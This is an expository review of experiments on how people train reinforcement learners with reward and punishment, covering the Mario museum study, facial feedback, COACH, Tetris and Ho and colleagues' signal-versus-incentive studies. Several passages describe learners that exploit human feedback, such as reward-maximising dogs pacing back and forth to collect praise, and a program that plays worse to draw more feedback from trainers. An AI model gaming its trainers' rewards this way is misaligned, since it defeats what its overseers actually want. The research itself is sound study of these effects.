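The largest study took place at the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam, where 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 trained agents to play Infinite Mario, a version of Super Mario Bros. Up to four people, usually a family or a group of friends, trained at the same time in one room, each facing away from the others. They could train for up to 15 minutes. Mario earned 100 points for finishing a level and 1 for each coin collected or monster killed. He lost 10 for dying and 0.01 for every time step.

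All the trainers saw a bar graph of their own agent's scores, so the control group resembles the performance group in the 2013 study. Two of the four groups also saw a leaderboard with the first names, scores and ranks of the people training in the same room. Li and colleagues told two groups, one with the leaderboard and one without, that their facial expressions would help train the agent.

Li, Hung and Whiteson (2015), in *A Large-Scale Study of Agents Learning from Human Reward*, reported that competition increased feedback when nobody had mentioned faces (p = 0.05) but less clearly when someone had (p = 0.15). The published effect sizes imply that these p values are one-tailed too, so the first is about 0.10 on a two-tailed test. The correlation between competing and giving feedback was also small, at 0.10. In the 2020 account of the same data, the researchers call the increase a nonsignificant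 trend.

Agents whose trainers competed ended up with slightly higher scores, but again the differences were not significant (p = 0.30 without the instruction about faces and 0.21 with it). These null results carry more weight than those of the smaller Tetris studies. With about 500 people, a comparison of everyone who competed with everyone who didn't would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. This rough estimate is somewhat optimistic, because relatives who train side by side and watch each other's scores are not independent.

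Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2016), in *Towards Learning from Implicit Human Reward*, then analysed the museum data differently and found that competition improved the agents (p = 0.035), most of all for the best trainers (p = 0.01). According to the 2020 account, the researchers had also sorted trainers by the level their final agent usually reached. This is a serious flaw, because the level reached is part of the outcome. If competition lifted someone's agent from the first level to the second, the analysis would attribute that gain to the trainer's new level category and not to competition. Because each level is worth 100 points, sorting also removes most of the spread in scores, so small remaining differences can look significant. The earlier comparison, which kept the groups as the researchers had assigned them, is more reliable and shows no clear effect.

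The score is also not a reliable measure of what the trainers wanted. Li and colleagues noticed that people began by teaching Mario to run to the right, which finishes the level and earns the 100 points. Later, many of them tried to teach more elaborate behaviour, such as picking up mushrooms, which earns no points, and the agents' scores fell. A leaderboard gives such a trainer a reason to give up on the mushrooms and go back to teaching Mario to run right. If competition had raised scores, it might have done so by leading trainers to pursue points instead of their own goals, which would mislead a system that is supposed to infer what people want.

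The sample also has weaknesses. The visitors chose to train a game character during a day out and decided when to stop, so the amount of feedback and the final agent partly reflect their patience. The researchers also excluded 63 people after assigning them to groups, some for pressing keys at random and some for interrupting their relatives. Competition could plausibly make interruptions more common, and if it did, the exclusions would have removed different kinds of people from different groups.

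### Told that smiles would count

Of the changes tested in these studies, the instruction about faces comes closest to altering only what trainers believed. Li and colleagues told 254 of the 498 visitors whose data they kept that, in addition to their key presses, a happy expression would count as positive reward and a sad one as negative. In fact, only the key presses trained any agent, because software could not read faces accurately enough in real time. The researchers expected the instruction to distract people and make their agents worse.

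It had no clear effect on how much people used the keys. The agents scored slightly lower, but not significantly (p = 0.21 without competition and 0.28 with it). The 2016 analysis found a significant harm among female trainers, especially girls under 13 (p = 0.008). This may be a real effect on a group that found the double task harder. But the analysis considered five factors (competition, faces, gender, age and level reached), which allow 31 separate effects and combinations. If the researchers tested them all, one or two would be significant by chance.

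The instruction did change people's faces. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, tracked 512 points on each face for one second before and after every key press. Visitors who believed that their expressions counted moved their mouths more than the control group. Competition increased movement over almost the whole face, even among people who had heard nothing about expressions.

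The researchers then trained a neural network to predict from these two-second clips whether the person had pressed the positive or the negative key. They tested it only on people whose clips were not in the training data. Random guessing would be right about half the time.

| Group | Visitors | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 109 | 66% |
| Told that faces count | 100 | 70% |
| Competition | 135 | 73% |
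| Both | 154 | 78% |

So believing that an agent was watching made trainers' faces a little easier to read, and competing with relatives made them easier still. An agent that actually learned from faces would have received a clearer signal from these trainers, though their expressions were partly acted.

To test whether such an agent could learn, Li and colleagues replaced each key press in the recorded sessions with the network's guess. In three of the groups, the resulting agents did only a little better than agents trained on random feedback. In the group with both competition and the instruction, the agents scored around 10 points, while agents trained on the real key presses, reduced to positive or negative, scored around 20. Both scores are low, since finishing one level of the game earns 100.

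Li and colleagues conclude that an agent can learn "solely" from feedback predicted from faces. But their simulation still relied on key presses, because it used facial expressions only from the moments when the trainer pressed a key. A live agent would have to distinguish smiles about Mario from smiles about a brother's score. The recorded behaviour also came from agents that had learned from key presses, so no trainer was reacting to a face-reading agent's mistakes.

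## Trainers told that the learner is already good or bad

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) told trainers that a virtual dog was already bad, alright or good at its task, and let them watch it behave that way. When every dog then took the same step, trainers tended to praise it if the dog had been bad and to punish it otherwise. The dogs did not learn from this feedback, so the experiment shows a change in the feedback trainers give but not its effect on learning.

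### One step with three histories

The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. They had to train the dog to walk across a grid to a yellow square as fast as possible without touching the green squares. MacGlashan and colleagues told them that earlier training had left their dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and showed them an example of each. Bad dogs walked straight through the green squares. Alright dogs avoided them but took a detour that began with a step to the left. Good dogs took the shortest route that avoided them.

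After each step, the participant set a slider that ran from a mild electric shock and scolding, through "Do Nothing", to praise and treats, recorded as a number from −50 to 50. Each person watched three preprogrammed walks. The first two were bad, alright or good, depending on the group, and the third was always alright. The researchers compared the groups' ratings of the first step of the third walk.

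| Group | First two walks | Mean rating | Median rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | Bad | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 |
| Steady | Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Degrading | Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

The improving group differed from both other groups (p < 0.01 for each, after correction for multiple comparisons), with large gaps of about 1.2 and 1.0 standard deviations. The evidence that the improving group's feedback was positive overall is weaker, because the researchers used a one-sided test and a two-sided test would give a p value of about 0.09. The median is well above the mean because some people punished the step severely while most praised it.

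MacGlashan and colleagues do not report how many people took part. Judging from their averages and test statistics, each group had perhaps 15 to 30, so the true differences between groups could be a good deal smaller or larger than the published ones.

Earlier studies found that trainers give less feedback as training goes on, which may be because they compare the learner with a rising standard or because they get tired. Fatigue is a poor explanation for the dog result, because every group rated the step after two walks, and tired people would probably leave the slider alone rather than switch from punishment to praise.

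Other explanations are harder to exclude. People in the improving group had heard that their dog was bad and had also watched it cross the green twice. Either could have lowered their expectations, and the experiment can't separate the two. The dogs also ignored all feedback during the first two walks. To people who had scolded a bad dog twice, the detour may have looked like obedience at last, whereas people who had scolded an alright dog for its detour saw it take the detour a third time. If people were praising the dog for listening or were annoyed at being ignored, their ratings could be much the same as if they were comparing the walk with the dog's usual performance.

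### Better than usual

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that people's feedback resembles the *advantage*, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Q(s, a) is the return the learner can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then behaves as usual, and V(s) is the return it can expect if it behaves as usual from state *s* onward. The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better the action is than what the learner usually does.

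Suppose an action is worth 5. If the trainer expects the learner to get 2, the action earns 5 − 2, or +3. If the trainer expects 8, the same action earns −3, even though the trainer wants the same thing in both cases.

Behaviour analysts, who study how reward and punishment change behaviour, teach trainers to give feedback of this kind. Under their rules, a trainer gradually stops praising an action the learner has mastered, praises large improvements more than small ones, and praises a half-right action at first but punishes it later. MacGlashan and colleagues show that feedback equal to the advantage follows all three rules. For example, as a learner comes to choose its best action every time, V(s) rises to equal Q(s, a) for that action, so the action's advantage shrinks to 0.

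The dog ratings fit this formula only partly. A dog that takes the same detour for the third time is doing what it usually does, so the advantage is 0, yet the steady group punished it. The degrading group, for whom the step was a decline, punished it slightly less on average, though the difference was not significant. Participants may have compared the detour with the good route they had seen in the examples instead of with their own dog's habits.

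In *Exploring Teaching with Evaluative Feedback*, Sarin and Cushman (2023) also found, with 243 participants, that teachers' ratings depended on the learner's earlier choices. A learner had to find one target among 64 objects, which varied in six features such as colour and shape, and the teacher could only rate its choices from "very bad" (−2) to "very good" (2). All learners made the same first three choices, the third of which matched the target's shape and colour. The fourth choice always matched two of the target's features, but which two varied by learner. Teachers gave an average of −0.27 to learners who kept the shape and added a new correct feature, −0.93 to those who kept the colour and added one, and −1.32 to those who dropped both and found two new ones.

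All these choices were equally close to the target, so a teacher who rated only closeness, or improvement in closeness, would have rated them the same. But the learners who had found the most new information got the worst ratings. Sarin and Cushman suggest that teachers were using feedback as a form of communication, trying to build on what they and the learner had already established. Their result supports the claim that feedback depends on the learner's past, but it doesn't support the claim that the advantage fully explains this dependence.

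### Stricter with a robot that usually succeeds

People may also form expectations from a learner's behaviour alone, when nobody has told them how good it is. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people supervised a robot arm as it put coloured shapes into matching holes, and could push the arm towards the right hole whenever they saw fit. They believed the robot was learning from them, but it followed a fixed plan that would succeed in 75% of its 64 attempts for half the participants and in 25% for the other half.

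People let fewer of the better robot's mistakes pass, although Wang and colleagues had expected them to trust it and let more pass. They missed 3% of the corrections the better robot needed and 11% of those the worse robot needed. They also corrected the better robot in 10% of the attempts that would have succeeded anyway, compared with 2% for the worse robot. The researchers suggest that people held the better robot to a higher standard and gave the worse one the benefit of the doubt.

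Fatigue is a more serious alternative explanation here than in the dog experiment, because the worse robot needed 48 corrections and the better one only 16. However, participants missed more corrections in the first half of the session than in the second, whereas growing fatigue would produce the opposite pattern.

Early impressions do not always have this effect. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked labels suggested by an AI system. Three errors at the start made them only slightly more likely to change correct labels later, and the researchers thought even this might be spurious. Three errors may be too few to set an expectation, or people who check written labels may judge each one on its own.

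### What a fixed label makes of changing standards

TAMER, the learner in the Tetris and Mario studies, treats feedback as a fixed label for an action in a state. Suppose a trainer expects actions worth 2 while the learner is poor, and so rates an action worth 5 at +3 ten times. After the learner improves, the trainer rates the same action −3 ten times. The best-fitting label is the average, 0. If the learner tried an action worth 3 only while it was poor, that action's label is +1. TAMER then ranks the action worth 3 above the action worth 5, although the trainer never preferred it. If newer ratings count for more, as they do when TAMER adjusts its weights after each signal, the better action's label falls below 0.

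A belief that stays constant during training does much less harm. A trainer who always expects 8 gives the two actions −3 and −5, and one who always expects 2 gives them +3 and +1. Both rank the actions correctly, so telling a trainer that the dog is "bad" could change nearly every rating without changing what TAMER learns. The ranking can become wrong when a trainer's expectation changes during training, or when a researcher pools ratings from trainers with different expectations. A constant belief has more effect on a method that only counts "right" and "wrong" signals, because the first trainer appears to call both actions wrong and the second appears to call both right.

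*Pref-GUIDE* compares ratings only within a window of ten ratings, about five seconds. The trainer's expectation should barely change in that time, so it cancels when the program subtracts one rating from another. The program treats differences below 5% of the scale as ties. The paper's evidence that trainers' standards drift is mainly plots of feedback from 50 people, in which similar behaviour received very different ratings, but inattention could also explain this.

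Votes on language models provide stronger evidence that absolute ratings drift while comparisons hold steady. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed about 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The analysis included only models that had not changed. In the 14 pairs of models that people judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Among the 2024 votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend.

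The same voters became harsher over time, so a change in who was voting can't be the whole explanation. They may have expected more or noticed more faults. Their harshness didn't depend on how strong the models in their previous comparison were, which suggests that their standards changed slowly. The votes show that the same label may mean something different from one year to the next, although they didn't come from an experiment on framing.

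### How COACH uses the same feedback

MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) for feedback that depends on the learner's current policy. It does not store a score for each action. It keeps a policy with adjustable numbers, or parameters, and uses feedback to make the action it just took more or less likely:

1. The program picks an action at random, according to the probabilities in its current policy.
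2. It calculates how a small change in each parameter would change the probability of that action, and divides the result by the probability. The division prevents common actions from gaining ground just because they receive feedback more often.
3. It adds the result to a fading record of recent actions, called an *eligibility trace*, so that one signal can affect several steps. People take about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react, so the program matches each signal to an action from slightly earlier.
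4. It multiplies the record by the trainer's feedback and a small step size, and adds the result to the parameters.

Without the trace and the delay, the update is

θ ← θ + α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a),

where θ is the list of parameters, α the step size, *f* the feedback, and π(s, a) the probability of the action. The symbol ∇ stands for the calculation in the second step. Suppose two actions are equally likely and the program takes the first. With α = 0.05 and feedback of +3, a standard form of the policy raises the first action's parameter by 0.075 and lowers the other's by the same amount. The probability of the first action rises from 50% to about 54%. Feedback of 0 changes nothing, so a trainer can stop praising a mastered action without weakening it.

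On average, the trainer's expectation does not affect this update. Since the program takes each action with probability π(s, a), the division in the formula cancels, and the average update in a state is proportional to the sum of f · ∇π(s, a) over all actions. If the feedback is Q(s, a) − v, where *v* is what the trainer expects in that state, the term containing *v* is −v times the sum of ∇π(s, a). That sum is 0 because the probabilities add up to 1.

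A trainer who wrongly believes that the learner is good therefore teaches COACH the same thing, on average, as one who knows that it is bad, provided the belief lowers every rating in a state by the same amount. If the belief makes the trainer overlook small mistakes or push the slider to its limit, its effect no longer cancels out. A wrong expectation can also make individual updates more erratic. If the trainer expects too little and praises everything, the learner may settle on a mediocre action before it has tried a better one.

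Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) identified another gap in COACH's guarantee in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*. The original algorithm leaves out the discount factor, so it behaves as though later rewards counted in full and may pass up a small nearby reward for a large one too distant to be worth it. Their version multiplies each update by the discount for that point in the episode. They proved that it converges with consistent feedback based on rewards, on whether actions are right or wrong, or on the advantage, though possibly only to a local optimum.

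### Tests with simulated trainers and a robot

To compare algorithms, MacGlashan and colleagues used a larger grid with a row of squares to avoid, and a computer program in place of a human trainer. They included Q-learning, a standard algorithm that tries to maximise total reward over time. They ran each combination 99 times.

| Simulated feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
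| +5 at the goal, −1 on squares to avoid | Learned well | Could fail | Poor without a trace, reasonable with one |
| Also +1 for each correct step | Did poorly | Slightly better than COACH | Learned well |
| The advantage | 14% of runs still poor after 100 episodes | 29% of runs never improved | Best of the three |

Q-learning failed with praise for each correct step because it could collect more praise by wandering than by finishing. The results for advantage feedback suggest that feedback which depends on the learner's policy can ruin training if the algorithm is designed for fixed labels. However, the simulated trainer knew the learner's policy exactly, which no person does. The paper's formula for its simplified TAMER also adds up the feedback for each action, whereas the original TAMER moves its prediction towards each new rating, so the 29% figure may not apply to TAMER as others have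 used it.

The researchers also trained a small wheeled robot to respond to a ball and a cylinder. COACH learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, while TAMER learned only the three simplest. In one case constructed for the purpose, the trainer taught TAMER to stay still near the ball by giving many quick rewards. When the robot later stayed still in view of both objects, the trainer gave a single reward, and the robot drove forward because the weak praise had lowered the label for staying below the label for moving. The only trainer was one of the researchers, who knew which algorithm was running and used the methods COACH was built for, so these results show what is possible but not how ordinary trainers would fare.

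### Programs that played worse when trainers fell silent

If people judge a learner by what it usually does, a learner could change their feedback by behaving worse. In their second Tetris experiment, published five years before the dog study, Knox and colleagues tested whether bad behaviour would make trainers give more feedback. They expected extra feedback to produce better players. Everyone knew they were teaching a TAMER program, and the researchers randomly assigned them to three groups:

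- **Greedy (19 people).** The program chose placements as it had in the first experiment.
- **Reactive (30 people).** The program chose worse placements when its trainer had recently given less feedback.
- **Yoked (30 people).** The program also chose worse placements at times, but it followed the feedback record of a matched trainer in the reactive group.

The yoked group controls for the effect of seeing bad play. Its trainers saw a program play badly on a similar schedule, but their own silence did not cause the bad play. If only the reactive group gave more feedback, the likely reason would be the link between silence and bad play.

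The program calculated recent feedback as a ratio, *a* / *b*. At every placement, it multiplied both numbers by 0.2, added 1 to *b*, and added 1 to *a* only if the trainer had given feedback. After steady feedback the ratio is 1. One placement without feedback cuts it to 0.2, and a second cuts it to 0.04, so the program reacted to missing feedback almost at once. It then chose at random among five placements, ranging from the one it ranked best to the one it ranked worst, and a low ratio made the poor ones more likely.

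In the full sample, the groups did not differ significantly in how often they gave feedback. The greedy group's programs learned to play better than those of the reactive group (p = 0.015) and the yoked group (p = 0.024), and the latter two did not differ significantly. Every program played greedily in the test games, so the gap reflects what the programs had learned and not deliberate bad moves.

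Knox and colleagues suggest two reasons. The misbehaving programs may have gathered feedback mostly on poor placements, and such feedback does little to help a program choose between good ones. Or frustrated trainers may have given worse feedback. They proposed labelling all the recorded placements with one fixed rule and retraining the programs, but did not report doing so. If the gap remained, the placements would be the cause.

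The dog experiment suggests a third possibility, that a trainer who keeps seeing bad moves may come to expect less and start praising mediocre ones. TAMER would store that praise as a lasting preference. Nobody has tested this explanation on the Tetris data.

### Only the successful trainers

Knox and colleagues then repeated the analysis without the unsuccessful trainers, reasoning that a program that never learned to play well can't noticeably misbehave. They kept people whose programs consistently cleared more than 10 lines per game, and ignored the first two blocks of training. When they dropped someone from the reactive or yoked group, they also removed that person's matched partner. This left 16 people in the greedy group and 10 in each of the others.

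In this subset, the reactive group gave feedback more often than the greedy group, but the difference was not significant at the 5% level (p < 0.1). The reactive group also gave more feedback on average than the yoked group. Only that comparison would show whether the link to the trainer's own silence mattered, and the researchers report no test of it. The paper's introduction nevertheless presents the increase in feedback as a finding.

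Selecting only successful trainers could have produced the increase by itself. Bad play made success less common, so the selection removed more people from the reactive group than from the greedy group. Successful trainers also gave more feedback in every group. Suppose half the trainers in each group are diligent and respond to 90% of placements, while the other half respond to 70%, regardless of how the program plays. If all the diligent trainers succeed, along with two thirds of the others in the greedy group but only one sixth in the reactive group, the successful trainers' average feedback would be 82% in the greedy group and 87% in the reactive group.

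## Rewards meant as signals and rewards meant as incentives

Trainers also have beliefs about what a reward does. Suppose an owner gives her dog a biscuit for walking towards the house. She may expect the dog to walk that way again to get another biscuit, which makes the biscuit an *incentive*. Or she may expect the dog to realise that she wants it to go that way, which makes the biscuit a *signal*. The two beliefs call for different patterns of reward, and a learner that treats signals as incentives can learn the wrong behaviour.

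In the main experiments on this question, people gave rewards that often worked as signals but failed as incentives. The researchers concluded that people meant them as signals. But nobody told one group of teachers that the learner collects rewards and another group that it interprets them as signals, so the evidence that teachers' beliefs about the learner caused this pattern is indirect.

### Rewards for an empty bowl

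In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to teach Sophie, a robot in a video game, to bake a cake. Sophie moved around a kitchen and experimented with flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray. Players dragged the mouse up to send a positive reward and down to send a negative one, on a scale from −1 to 1. They could also click on an object to show that the reward was about it. The program ignored the choice of object, which the researchers recorded only to learn what people meant.

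Sophie learned by Q-learning, which applies a reward to what has just happened, and the instructions described the rewards as feedback. Yet 15 of the 18 players rewarded the bowl or the tray while it stood empty on the shelf, before Sophie had done anything with it. Thomaz and colleagues concluded that these players were telling Sophie what to pick up next, and many players said so in interviews. Eight players gave fewer than half of their object rewards to the object Sophie had last used.

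The program could not interpret such hints. If Sophie had just put down the eggs and the player rewarded the bowl to mean "take this next", the program credited the reward to putting down the eggs. In a follow-up also called *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) modified the robot to use guidance about its next action, and its learning improved significantly on several measures.

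Players also gave more reward than punishment, with positive rewards making up 69.8% of the total on average. Most players already favored positive rewards in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still doing badly. They may have wanted to encourage her, or they may have given up on punishment because a Q-learner shows no immediate reaction to it and so seems to ignore it. The 2006 experiment can't separate these explanations. Thomaz and colleagues planned to explore both in a new version of the game, in which players could send encouragement separately from feedback and Sophie would, where possible, undo her last action after a punishment.

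Players' beliefs about Sophie changed as they trained her. The number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training, and some players explained that they had realized their feedback was helping, even though Sophie didn't respond immediately. Many also stopped clicking on objects after noticing that it made no difference. The group was small, there was no comparison condition, and a software error cut four sessions short. These observations suggest that people adjust their rewards to what they think the learner does with them, but other things also change during a session, including how well the robot bakes.

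### One set of rewards, two learners

Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, argue that learners do best when they treat other people's rewards as information. In one example, a toddler struggles to open a box. Her mother smiles at her efforts and then has to leave, but the toddler keeps trying and eventually succeeds. If she had only wanted smiles, she would have had no reason to continue.

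In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) built formal models of a learner that treats rewards as signals and one that treats them as incentives, then tested which of the two people's rewards would suit.

The *reward-maximising* learner treats feedback as something to collect. The value it gives to action *a* in state *s* at time *t* is

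Q(sₜ, aₜ) = fₜ + max_π E_π[γfₜ₊₁ + γ²fₜ₊₂ + … | sₜ, aₜ],

where *f* is the teacher's feedback, γ the discount factor, and π the policy the learner follows afterwards. In words, the value of an action is the feedback it earns now plus the most feedback the learner can expect to earn later. The learner picks the action with the highest value.

The *action-signalling* learner assumes that the teacher has a target policy π* in mind and that feedback is evidence about it. It applies Bayes' rule:

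P(π* | hₜ) ∝ P(π*) · ∏ P(fᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ, π*).

Here hₜ is the history of states, actions and feedback so far, P(π*) is the probability of the policy before any feedback, and the product runs over every piece of feedback. To find the action most likely to be correct in each state, the learner adds up the probabilities of all the policies that include each action, then picks the action with the highest total.

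To run this model, Ho and colleagues set the likelihood of feedback f to 1 / (1 + e^(−2f)) if the action is correct and 1 / (1 + e^(2f)) if it is not. Feedback therefore multiplies the odds that the action is correct by e^(2f). If an action has a 50% chance of being correct, mild praise of 0.5 raises the chance to 73%, and a biscuit worth 1 raises it to 88%. Feedback of 0 changes nothing. More biscuits make this learner more certain that the action is correct, but it does not choose actions in order to get biscuits.

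### How a dog can profit by not going home

The two learners can respond very differently to the same rewards. Suppose a dog is two steps from its house. Its owner gives +1 for a step forward, −0.5 for a step back, and +1 for entering the house, which ends the walk. The discount factor is 0.9. If the dog goes straight home, its return is

1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9.

If it steps forward and back forever, each pair of steps is worth 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. Each later pair counts for 0.81 times as much as the one before, so the total is

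0.55 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 2.9.

A reward-maximising dog therefore never goes home. Ho and colleagues call this kind of loop a *positive reward cycle*. An action-signalling dog goes home because it takes the same feedback to mean that forward is right and back is wrong.

The owner could break the cycle by punishing backward steps more. When the dog is next to the house, entering earns 1. Stepping back incurs the penalty but puts the dog where it can earn 1.9, which is worth 0.9 × 1.9 = 1.71 after discounting. The penalty must therefore be at least 0.71 for entering to be as good as stepping back. Other changes would also work, as the table shows. Each row changes only one number.

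| What changes | In the example | For going home to be at least as good |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for a step back | 0.5 | 0.71 or more |
| Reward for a step forward | 1 | about 0.77 or less |
| Reward for entering the house | 1 | about 2.1 or more |
| Discount factor | 0.9 | about 0.82 or less |
| Effort the dog spends on each step | 0 | about 0.12 or more |

Ho and colleagues prove that if a teacher's feedback stays fixed and a repeatable cycle of actions earns more reward than the target behaviour, a reward-maximising learner will not settle on the target behaviour. They reason that teachers who mean their rewards as incentives should avoid such cycles, or remove them once the learner starts to exploit them, while teachers who mean their rewards as signals have no reason to do either.

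### Feedback on single steps

Their task used a three-by-three grid of tiles. A virtual dog started in the bottom left corner and had to reach its house in the top right corner by going up twice and right twice. The other four tiles were a garden it had to stay out of.

In the first experiment, 40 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk each watched 24 different dogs take a single step, covering every possible step from every tile. After each step, they gave feedback on a slider like the one in MacGlashan and colleagues' dog experiment, here scored from −1 for a shock to 1 for treats. Ho and colleagues left out one person because of a technical problem.

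Of the remaining 39 people, 36 had created at least one positive cycle. For back-and-forth walks on the path, the researchers counted a cycle as positive if both steps earned a reward. For longer loops through the garden, they used each person's answers about whether a dog would prefer a given mixture of scoldings and praise to nothing. They also calculated the best policy for a reward-maximising dog under each person's ratings. With a discount factor of 0.99, the dog returned to a tile it had already visited in 38 of the 39 cases.

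This result is weaker evidence for the signalling hypothesis than it appears from the counts. Only 15 people rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones, as the action-signalling model assumes. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even one that led away from the house, and the remaining eight followed various patterns. A reward for walking backwards makes it easy to gain reward by repeating a cycle, but it also misleads an action-signalling learner, which takes it to mean that walking backwards is correct. Ho and colleagues suggest that these people may have been teaching the dogs to stay on the path before teaching them the way home.

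The design also made cycles hard to notice, because each dog took one step and received one piece of feedback. A cycle appeared only when the researchers combined one person's ratings of several dogs. A person who meant every treat as an incentive might not have considered what a single dog could earn by walking in circles.

Another 80 people did the same task with different labels on the slider. Half could give the dog physical feedback (a shock, a tap, a rub or a biscuit), while the other half had only degrees of scolding and praise. The two groups created positive cycles about equally often (36 of 40 and 35 of 40), so the result doesn't seem to depend on whether the feedback is physical or verbal.

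### A dog that improved on schedule

In the second set of experiments, each person trained one dog for several "days". The dog followed a script, so it improved regardless of what the trainer did. Trainers still found it fairly responsive, rating it 3.45 out of 5 on average in the first of the two experiments.

On its last day in that experiment, the dog walked a six-step loop, up the path and back through the garden. Two of the steps were wrong. For the 37 people whose data the researchers kept, the rewards they gave over the whole loop added up to +0.67 on average (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 1.06). Rewards for correct steps had fallen over the days, but they still averaged 0.65.

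The dog had performed perfectly for only two days by then, so Ho and colleagues ran a longer version with 41 people and seven perfect days. The average total for the loop fell to +0.19, which was not significantly different from 0, and rewards for correct steps fell to 0.43. This result is less clear than the first because incentives don't have to disappear to avoid cycles. Ho and colleagues point out that trainers could have made the loop's total negative and that other cycles may have remained. But the decline also fits feedback that depends on how well the learner already performs, and such a decline could eventually remove a cycle whether or not the trainer had thought about one.

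### Learners that exploited the rewards

The third set of experiments is the most important because the learners actually learned from people's feedback and could exploit it. Ho and colleagues ran three experiments with 180 people each. In each experiment, two of the six groups trained action-signalling learners and the other four reward-maximising ones. Participants had ten days of up to ten steps each, and were told they would get a bonus that depended on how well the learner later did alone.

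The dogs in the first experiment took a random step 20% of the time, and those in the second never did. In the third, the learner was a four-year-old boy named Alex, who had to walk to the bathroom without stepping on a white carpet. Trainers could scold or praise Alex mildly or strongly.

Simulations showed that people could have taught all six learners. A simulated teacher succeeded with every one by giving a large reward for entering the house and punishing steps into the garden or backwards along the path. A simulated teacher that instead rewarded each correct step did well mainly with the action-signalling learners.

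The human teachers' results resembled those of the second simulated teacher. In all three experiments, people taught every kind of learner to stay mostly on the path, but were significantly more successful at getting action-signalling learners to finish the task. The reward-maximising learners often walked back and forth collecting praise. Learners that were better at finding rewards were less likely to do what their teachers wanted. *Model-based* learners, which know the layout of the grid and can plan ahead, were harder to train than *model-free* ones, which learn by trial and error.

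Teachers did not adapt in the way that would have helped. In the first experiment, reward-maximising dogs received about the same average reward for correct steps on the path as action-signalling dogs (p = 0.86). The published standard errors suggest that the true gap was at most about 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1. Model-based dogs, which exploited rewards best, received about 0.1 more than model-free dogs. In the second experiment, reward-maximising dogs received slightly more for the correct steps closest to the house, perhaps because people who saw a dog hesitate at the door thought it needed more encouragement. With Alex, the researchers detected no differences.

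This analysis covers only the rewards for the correct steps before the last one. Ho and colleagues note that teachers can also break a cycle by punishing wrong steps more, but they do not report whether teachers of reward-maximising learners did so. If those teachers did, it was usually not enough. Teachers had at most 100 chances to give feedback, and nobody told them how the learner worked. They did not work out the problem in that time, but might have done better with a correct description of the learner.

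### Cycles that people create by mistake

Ho and colleagues mention that positive reward cycles are a common mistake even among people who understand reinforcement learning, a fact that weakens their main inference. Researchers who write a reward function for a program certainly mean it as an incentive, and they still create cycles by accident. A cycle in a volunteer's feedback therefore doesn't prove that the volunteer was sending signals. People may just find it hard to foresee what a sequence of rewards will lead to.

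The third set of experiments weakens this objection, because teachers watched the learner pace back and forth and still did not cut its rewards. But a teacher who meant to give incentives might not notice the problem, or might notice it and not know how to fix it.

A second alternative is that people think of rewards as incentives, but assume the learner cares only about the next reward. With a discount factor of 0, the dog in the worked example enters the house, because entering gains 1 immediately while stepping back loses 0.5. This short-sighted dog and one that understands signals can learn from nearly the same feedback. In the first experiment, most people thought a dog would accept some scolding for enough praise. For example, 32 of 39 said it would prefer two scoldings and three praises to nothing. This suggests they thought dogs could weigh several events together, though not necessarily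 plan for them.

### Which Q-learners people can teach

In *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) varied how far ahead the learner looked. They reasoned that people would be best at teaching the learner that most resembled the one they imagined. They recruited 791 people on Mechanical Turk and analysed the results of 749, who trained 2,044 virtual dogs in total.

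Each dog stood in a row of four tiles with the door to its house at the right end. It had to learn to go right from every tile, but it started next to the door and returned there whenever it went home. The teacher therefore had to get it away from the door by rewarding it for going left or punishing it for going right, and later teach it the opposite. Each dog had up to 40 steps.

A Q-learner updates its estimate with the formula

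Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α(f + γ · max Q(s′, a′)),

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The *learning rate* α sets how much the newest feedback counts. All the Q-learners had α = 0.9 but differed in γ. Chuang and colleagues also tested two simplified action-signalling learners, which added up or averaged the feedback for each action. A "brain scanner" on the screen showed what the dog preferred at each tile. For half of the people, it also previewed how the dog's preferences would change as they moved the slider.

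| Learner | Success with preview | Success without preview |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learner, γ = 0 | 51% | 47% |
| Q-learner, γ = 0.1 | 47% | 47% |
| Q-learner, γ = 0.45 | 37% | 35% |
| Q-learner, γ = 0.9 | 22% | 25% |
| Adds up feedback | 30% | 33% |
| Averages feedback | 27% | 26% |

The type of learner made a significant difference, but the preview did not significantly affect success and only slightly reduced the number of steps that successful teachers needed. They took 21 to 25 steps on average, while the best possible teacher would take 11. Chuang and colleagues proved that such a teacher, who knows exactly how the learner works and can give rewards of any size, needs the same number of steps for every learner in this family. They concluded that people assume the learner responds strongly to the latest reward and doesn't look ahead.

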